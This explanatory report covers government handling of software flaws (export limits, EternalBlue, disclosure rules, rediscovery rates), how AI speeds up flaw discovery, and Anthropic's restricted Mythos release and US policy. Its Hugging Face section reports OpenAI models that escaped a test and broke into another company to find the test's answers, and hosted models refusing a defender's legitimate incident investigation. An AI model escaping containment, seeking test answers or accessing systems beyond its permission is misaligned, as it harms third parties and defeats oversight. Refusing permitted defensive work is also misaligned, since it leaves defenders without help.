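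Secrecy may also have kept GCHQ from making part of the discovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that people working to protect an army did not see the problems of businesses and private correspondents. They did not think of the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Researchers working in the open thought of it quickly, and much of the internet's security now depends on it.

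### American export limits on encryption

During the Cold War the United States classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. The aim was to let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, keep reading foreign messages. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. In June 2026 the government extended the export licence requirement to Anthropic's two most capable AI models, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

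The limits became awkward in the 1990s, when web browsers began to need encryption to protect credit card numbers. The government would readily approve exports only if the keys were short, which meant 40 bits for the key that scrambled the messages and 512 bits for the RSA key used to exchange it. Each extra bit in a scrambling key doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

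In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with the export version in eight days. Anyone with access to a university's machines could now exploit a weakness intended for the NSA.

American companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer strong encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to intelligence and police work. That year the Clinton administration took civilian encryption off the munitions list and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government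 dropped most of the export limits on ordinary commercial products in January 2000.

Many servers and browsers still supported the weak keys fifteen years after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick many browsers into accepting a 512-bit export key, which by then took hours and about $100 of rented computing to break. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were open to the attack at first, including the NSA's own. In May researchers announced Logjam, a similar flaw that affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites. Americans were exposed to both flaws, although the limits had never applied to software sold in the United States.

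The limits probably made a good deal of foreign traffic easier for the government to read for a decade. But they worked only while few others could break the weaker keys, and that period ended well before the rules did.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit that used a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary, and said officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

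The agency told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing NSA tools in August 2016. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded payment and spread by itself to other unpatched machines.

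WannaCry used a flaw that the NSA had kept for spying on America's rivals, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts and almost 600 family doctors' practices, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The damage might have been much worse if Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, had not found a way to halt the spread the same day. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used the same flaw in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world.

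The patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck, and any organisation that had installed it was safe from that flaw. Slow patching was as much to blame as the NSA's secrecy, although earlier disclosure would have given organisations years to install the patch. Slow patching remains the larger problem in most break-ins. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that much of the exploitation companies suffer involves flaws that are already public. Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025.

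The NSA could lose control of its tools through use as well as theft, because using an exploit gives the target a chance to study it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used some NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an American attack.

The harm this episode caused is public, but the intelligence the NSA gained is secret, so nobody outside the government can judge whether keeping the flaw was worthwhile.

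### Disclosure rules in the United States and China

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell software makers about flaws it finds. The process existed before EternalBlue leaked, but the White House did not publish the full rules until November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

An agency that finds a flaw nobody else is known to have found submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to respond. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its ten members include the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Commerce. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how useful it could be to intelligence agencies and the police, and the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides on disclosure, the government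 tries to inform the software's maker within seven working days. Otherwise the board reconsiders every year.

An important gap in the process is that its rules allow the government to buy a flaw from a company, or receive one from an ally, under an agreement that forbids disclosing it. The board's members also mostly represent departments concerned with security, diplomacy and commerce, so the board considers a hospital's interest in a patch only if one of those departments raises it.

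Through its 2021 rule, the Chinese state learns of software flaws that others have found. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also restricts sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) adds that some Chinese flaws appear only in the national database, which publishes them in irregular batches.

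A central register can help defenders, because a ministry that knows about a dangerous flaw can warn power companies before the public hears of it. But most makers need far longer than two days to write a patch. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to makers and publishes the dates. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If Chinese companies take about as long, their government knows about a typical flaw for three months before anyone can install a patch.

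In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how these reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule might explain why Chinese groups were using more zero-days. Neither proves that the ministry uses flaws from the register in attacks.

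The ministry also seems to expect reports that the rule does not strictly require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, which a vast number of programs use, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. Alibaba had done what security researchers generally recommend, and the punishment gave other Chinese companies a reason to tell the state first.

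### How often others find the same flaw

A government that keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it. In 2005 Rescorla argued that attackers seldom find the same flaws as defenders, which would make secrecy fairly safe. The same year Andy Ozment answered with data from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws. Two much larger studies in 2017 produced quite different figures.

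*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of the private group that found the flaws and wrote the exploits. They checked whether each flaw had since become public, and estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

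*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7% had reports from at least two independent finders. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, which had only 57 flaws in the sample, to 21.9% for Android.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
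|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 from one private group | 2,679 reported to software makers |
| Counted as found again | Someone else made the flaw public | A second party reported it, usually before the patch |
| Found again within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
| Found again within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% (Chrome) to 21.9% (Android) |

The flaws Ablon and Bogart studied are probably more like the ones a government would keep, since the group chose them for use in exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. But the sample is small, and nobody can check it because it is secret. Dates were available for only about 127 of the flaws. The two main results are also less consistent than they seem. If flaws became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean 13 to 14%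 became public each year, more than twice the published 5.7%. Some of the difference may arise because the 5.7% is a median of one-year rates that varied widely.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, who thought the study's lifetimes were far too long. He put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Ablon and Bogart's data partly support him, because exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

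Herr and colleagues probably missed many rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, and a criminal never has a reason to report it. Record-keeping was also poor. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. But some of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues did count were not independent, because researchers watch one another's work and search the same places.

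In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues combined higher rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock, and concluded that flaws the American government was keeping might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this estimate from the revised version because nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from others. They mention that one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak had already been found and patched, but warn against reading much into a sample of five.

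Neither study measures how often a hostile intelligence agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. This is what matters most to critics of secrecy, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes, and public reports are only a rough guide to it.

The risk from a single flaw can still look small while the risk from a whole stock is large. If others find a flaw with probability r each year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

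(1 − r)ᵗ

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the flaw has a 75% chance of staying secret for five years, about as long as the NSA used EternalBlue. At 12.7% a year, it has a 51% chance, though the higher rate probably overstates the risk in later years, because most of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues counted came within months. Even at the lower rate, if an agency keeps twenty flaws, there is a 69% chance that someone else will find at least one of them within a year, assuming the finds are independent. Theft adds to the risk, and a thief may take the whole stock at once.

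Ablon and Bogart decline to say whether governments should stockpile flaws. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one gives the public little protection, because attackers can use another. If flaws are scarce, a secret one is likely to stay secret. Both possibilities favour keeping flaws. But the harm from a single rediscovered flaw may be so great that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. WannaCry supports this argument for disclosure when the flaw is in software that nearly everybody uses, but it is much weaker evidence when the flaw is in equipment that only a rival's army uses.

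### How AI changes the life of a secret flaw

AI weakens the argument for keeping flaws because it gives far more people the ability to search for them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of U undiscovered flaws that changes at the rate

dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

Programmers add η new flaws a year. Without AI, people would find each flaw at a rate of λ a year, and AI multiplies that rate by k. The last term, χ, covers flaws that disappear without anyone noticing, for example when a company replaces old code.

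If χ is ignored, a flaw stays hidden for 1/(kλ) years on average. If we take Ablon and Bogart's figure of 6.9 years as the average without AI, a fivefold speed-up would reduce it to about 17 months and a tenfold speed-up to about 8 months. The pool of hidden flaws would eventually shrink in the same proportion. With 100 new flaws a year, it would settle at about 690 without AI and 69 with the tenfold speed-up. People would still find 100 flaws a year in the long run, because that is how many programmers add. An agency could no longer build up a stock that lasted for years, but it could keep finding new flaws if it searched fast enough.

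The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which they are not. When someone else finds a flaw that a government is already exploiting, the exploit stops working only if the second finder reports the flaw and users install the patch. If the second finder is a criminal who keeps it secret, the government's exploit still works, but its own citizens are in more danger.

Early evidence from 2026 suggests that rediscovery has become much more common. In April Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. Tarreau added that the team now received daily reports of the same flaw from two different people, which had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" because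 people were finding the same things with the same tools. The project's new guidance, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, describes flaws that surface among several researchers "often on the same day". Linux's maintainers now want people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public.

People who find a software flaw have traditionally given the software's maker about 90 days to write a patch before they publish the flaw, assuming that nobody else will find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues report a case from October 2026 in which three parties found the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites use, within six weeks. Someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

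Old flaws are also becoming public faster. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. These are the flaws a government is most likely to have held for years. But most of the increase followed a general surge in which reports more than doubled. Outside Linux, the age is known for only 2 to 3% of flaws, and few records identify the tool that found the flaw, so the share due to AI is uncertain.

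Attackers do not yet seem to be running out of flaws to exploit. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first listed attack has stayed at two to five days since 2022. Mosk found that large American companies with early access to Claude Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The companies may mostly have been fixing flaws that no attacker had found.

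If secret flaws expire sooner, a government has less to lose by disclosing them. It may also use them sooner or replace them faster. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five working cyberweapons would cost the Marine Corps between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Most of that range came from uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complicated the weapons would be. Shorter lives would raise the cost, but AI also makes new flaws cheaper to find, so the total cost could rise or fall.

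The best model might still give a government a stock of flaws that nobody else could find. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin considers whether defenders will eventually find nearly everything, leaving attackers with no zero-days, or whether each new generation of models will uncover more elaborate flaws. In the second case, a flaw that only the best model can find stays secret roughly until other models catch up. By AISI's mid-2026 estimate, open-weight models would catch up in four to seven months, whereas the NSA could use EternalBlue for more than five years.

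## Claude Mythos: a frontier model given to selected defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large companies and other defenders access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It kept the model off general release because it believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. An intelligence agency with the best model, by contrast, can keep the flaws it finds to itself.

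### The decision to withhold the model

Anthropic set out its reasons in its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared that some would be less careful with them. Anthropic also had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to develop them on a weaker model first and eventually to offer models of this class to everyone.

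An earlier draft had leaked by accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The draft was a blog post, so it is not evidence of what the company thought in private.

Eleven organisations joined at the launch: the large technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. A short list of partners could still protect many people,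 because a flaw repaired in Windows or Linux is fixed for everyone who installs the update.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members were based in more than fifteen countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

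Rivalry between states played some part in Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. In its April announcement, Anthropic named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. But it would have had much the same reason to withhold the model if it had worried only about criminals, and a company's appeals to national competition are weak evidence of its motives.

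### When a head start is long enough

A head start protects an organisation from a particular flaw only if the repair is complete before an attacker has a comparable model. Let v be the time needed to find and verify the flaw, r the time from reporting it to releasing a patch, i the time the organisation takes to install the patch, and L the length of the lead. The head start works if

v + r + i < L

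Suppose that verifying a flaw takes a month and installing the patch takes another. Lbath and colleagues found a median of about three and a half months from report to fix, so the whole repair would take about five and a half months. A seven-month lead would leave about six weeks to spare, while a four-month lead would end about two weeks before the patch was available.

The time it takes to install a fix varies most. A web browser usually updates itself within days, but a hospital scanner may wait a year for its next service. A head start that is ample for one organisation can therefore be too short to help another, even when both depend on the same repaired software.

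The length of the lead also depends on which competitor matters. OpenAI made the comparable GPT-5.5 generally available within weeks, although it could still monitor its customers for misuse. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos in six to twelve months, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 had partly caught up by July.

The argument also assumes that later models will find the same flaws as Mythos. If they found quite different ones, repairing the flaws Mythos found would do little to stop attackers who used those models. The duplicate reports that Linux's maintainers received in 2026 suggest that the overlap is large. That makes the head start more useful, because defenders are then likely to repair the flaws that attackers would have found next.

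### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

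Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and by 22 May had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. Only 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, which would tend to be the quick ones.

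The difference seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw. Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos. Their own staff were fixing their own code, whereas an open-source flaw had to go through outside reviewers and then to a maintainer who might have another full-time job.

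Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work, which cover all its models and flaws of every severity. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

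Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch, and patches released by maintainers still have to reach users. In May Anthropic had explained the low number partly by the usual 90 days for writing a patch. It added that it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them, and that the people receiving its reports were already overloaded. The 90-day period explains less now. Even if every patch so far was for one of the roughly 2,500 flaws Anthropic had reported by early September, about three quarters of those flaws still had none two months later.

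The early September figure comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. At that time Anthropic counted 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over the next two months it found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while maintainers patched 208, so the backlog was clearly growing. At about a hundred patches a month, the flaws that Anthropic had already reported by November would take more than three years to clear. The actual time would probably be shorter, because some reports are mistaken or trivial and maintainers can fix several flaws at once.

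Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed the 421 patches, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude judged 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Eighteen flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten of its reviewed findings were real, since the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But a finding can be withdrawn for reasons other than being false, and a flaw can be real without being worth a maintainer's time. The evidence that Claude overrates severity is stronger, because Anthropic's own reviewers had confirmed as serious only 62% of the findings they checked.

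A backlog of unreported flaws could also be stolen. In November Anthropic had a list of nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported. Many may be false or minor, but a thief who took the list could skip much of the searching, as the Shadow Brokers did when they stole from the NSA. Anthropic keeps the details private but publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

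On 8 October Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented, because a repaired flaw leaves no record of the attacks that would have used it. Mosk's finding that attackers exploited about as many flaws as before is consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

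On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Later that month, an American export order temporarily interrupted access to both.

Fable 5 relies on separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about computer security, an older and weaker model answers it instead, and the user is told. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours but did not find a universal jailbreak, which is a way round the safeguards that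 works on nearly any request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

The split lets a company sell a model to everyone for writing software or analysing contracts while restricting only the skills it considers dangerous. Security workers without special access lose most, because those are the skills they ask for help with. Even in October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its general models as blocking "most cyber work", though ordinary tasks such as reviewing code and repairing known flaws remained available.

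Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Only a week later, it considered its new ones ready. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the difficulty was precision. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and it admitted that the ones it released with Fable 5 would catch some harmless requests.

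### Widening access from August to December

In August Anthropic began letting more defenders benefit from the model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model their own instructions, and that a product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes is much safer because a customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, which its large business customers could use on their own code, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

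In October it opened direct access to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised attempts to break into an organisation, to test its defences | The same kind of test on critical systems such as power grids |
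| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The original Glasswing members moved to the highest level. Individual applicants need a paid account and official photo identification. Organisations have to show that they are registered businesses and meet security standards, which get stricter at each level and will tighten for Defense Access on 15 December. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the American government, so a foreign company that tests a power grid may need that government's approval as well as Anthropic's.

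The November models followed the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and, through Defense Access, to approved individuals. By December, Anthropic still decided who could use the model's full cyber capability, though it was no longer choosing just a few dozen partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already described this power in June. Security companies used to compete mainly on people, data and equipment, and now they also need an AI developer's approval to get the best tools.

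### Other explanations for the restriction

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power in April to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, which would have been a reason to prefer a small group of users. Once partners had used up their credits, they were to pay $25 for each million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much, but Anthropic still planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would pay extra until there was enough capacity.

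But a company that is short of chips can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses. It gains little by sending security questions, which come up in fewer than 5% of sessions, to a weaker model. By November the shortage could not explain the distinction between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because they were the same model at the same price (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives it as $8 and $40 per million tokens). Scarce computing power may well have influenced how the model was first released, but it does not explain why only approved users can still get its full cyber capability.

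In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found the low number of patches suspicious. One reader noted that the publicity coincided with Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Schneier was right that outsiders could not check most of the figures in June, and Garrity's later comparison found inconsistencies in them. The claim that Mythos was no better than other models is harder to accept for April. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network in tests by AISI, which was not seeking investors, and Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws with Mythos's help. By June the claim was more reasonable, since GPT-5.5 had been available for weeks. The small number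 of patches is at least as consistent with a shortage of maintainers as with deception, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to publish such a low number.

Anthropic probably gained a lot of attention and some customers by describing its product as too dangerous to sell, but the danger could still be real. A company can have good safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, and outsiders cannot tell from the public record which mattered more.

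### What the restriction cost Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal data and several credentials. The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. To understand more than 17,000 recorded actions, its staff first tried frontier models that other companies ran and sold access to.

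Those models refused. Hugging Face found that their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because investigating an attack means giving a model large amounts of the attacker's own material. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also meant that the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside its systems, whereas Anthropic, for example, normally keeps a record for 30 days of everything customers send to its Mythos-class models.

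Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or say which country they came from. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that they were American and that GLM-5.2 came from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. They had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The attacking models therefore had few safeguards while the models Hugging Face tried first had strict ones, although nobody had planned this imbalance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

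Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them, so it has some interest in telling this story. But it said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Its account also suggests that the refusals did limited damage in this case. The company had experts, suitable machines and a replacement model, and it contained the intrusion. An organisation with none of these resources would have lost much more time.

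The company advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Anthropic's programme now covers this kind of investigation, which removes part of the problem for anyone already approved. Even a quick decision, made in two days, is a long wait during an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several of its internal systems in a single weekend.

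The incident is also awkward for a government concerned about rivalry. Restrictions on American models are meant partly to keep dangerous skills away from hostile states, but here they apparently led an American company to depend on a Chinese model in an emergency. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but any defender who follows Hugging Face's advice will look for a capable open-weight model, and some of the best are Chinese.

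### Defenders with few staff

Small organisations used to have some protection simply because they were not worth much effort. Suppose an intrusion costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p. The attacker profits only if the prize is worth more than

c / p

If an attempt by skilled people costs $20,000 and one in four succeeds, a target must be worth more than $80,000 for an attack to be profitable. If a model makes the attempt for $200, close to the computing cost of AISI's December test, the threshold falls to $800 at the same success rate. The $20,000 is an invented figure, and a real criminal has other costs, such as collecting a ransom without getting caught. But a fall of roughly this size would make clinics, schools and village water companies worth attacking for the first time.

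*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gave a similar warning in 2025 about organisations that are slow to modernise. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which advise on computer security, warned more broadly in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. They said attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

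Glasswing left out small organisations because it favoured partners whose failure could harm millions of people. That is a sensible way to use a scarce resource, but it rules out nearly every local hospital. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, Glasswing covered at most one in a thousand of them.

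Organisations without access to the model still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but how much they benefit depends on whether the patch is installed on their own systems. A clinic whose computers update automatically gets nearly the same protection as a bank. A water company with old pumping equipment may get none, and the published patch may even help its attackers by revealing the flaw.

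Giving that water company an account would not solve the problem either. Mythos might list two hundred flaws for an engineer who already cannot keep up with ten. Since October Anthropic has let approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers, who receive the finished work and never operate the model. This suits small organisations better, if they can pay. Anthropic has also begun scanning open-source projects for free and sending its own engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, starting with power, water and transport. Providing enough engineers is much harder than providing access to a model, and many of the machines that need securing belong to organisations that have never employed a security specialist.

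## United States government decisions on frontier models in 2026

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos itself, but from June 2026 the American government took part in such decisions through an executive order (an instruction from the president to government departments), an export ban and a framework for testing models before release. On 21 May President Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason not to get in the way of AI companies. An order from his commerce secretary on 12 June, which referred to the danger from China and Russia, led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide.

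### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of AI companies, but called off the ceremony that day. Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues reported for Reuters that he disliked unspecified parts of the order and did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have created a voluntary arrangement for companies to involve the government before releasing advanced models. Industry advocates feared that this would reduce profits by delaying new models or forcing companies to change them.

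Trump named China as his reason when he postponed the order, but there were other explanations. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a campaign against the order, the night before the planned signing, by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build large models. Because Trump had just heard from people with commercial reasons to oppose the order, it is hard to tell how much rivalry with China influenced his decision.

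He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the final order gives it up to 30. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, one of its directors, thought the two texts were otherwise much the same and that Sacks had secured the delay but lost the larger argument.

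The sixty days matter because leads in AI are short. If an American developer has a lead of four to seven months, as AISI's figures suggest, holding back a finished model for three months while foreign competitors keep working would cut that lead to between one and four months. A one-month review would leave a lead of three to six months. The loss would be smaller if competitors learn a lot from studying American models, since the delay would then slow them too. The government could also use the time to repair its own systems.

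The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave departments a month or two to do most of the work it required. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the government's civilian networks, was responsible for much of that work.

| Measure | Led by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Security orders for civilian agencies, and help for states, hospitals, banks and utilities in getting AI tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
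| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Search for existing grants that could fund AI flaw detection | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| More hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Classified cyber benchmark and voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The benchmark is a secret process for assessing a model's cyber capability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it and choose the other early users together with officials. These steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using them to create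 a licence requirement.

The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check what people find and decide which patches are most urgent. Linux's maintainers now often receive the same report twice, so it could prevent a lot of wasted effort. But the NSA, which helps to run the clearinghouse, also exploits flaws as part of its work, and the order does not require the agency to hand over the flaws it finds during its 30 days with a new model.

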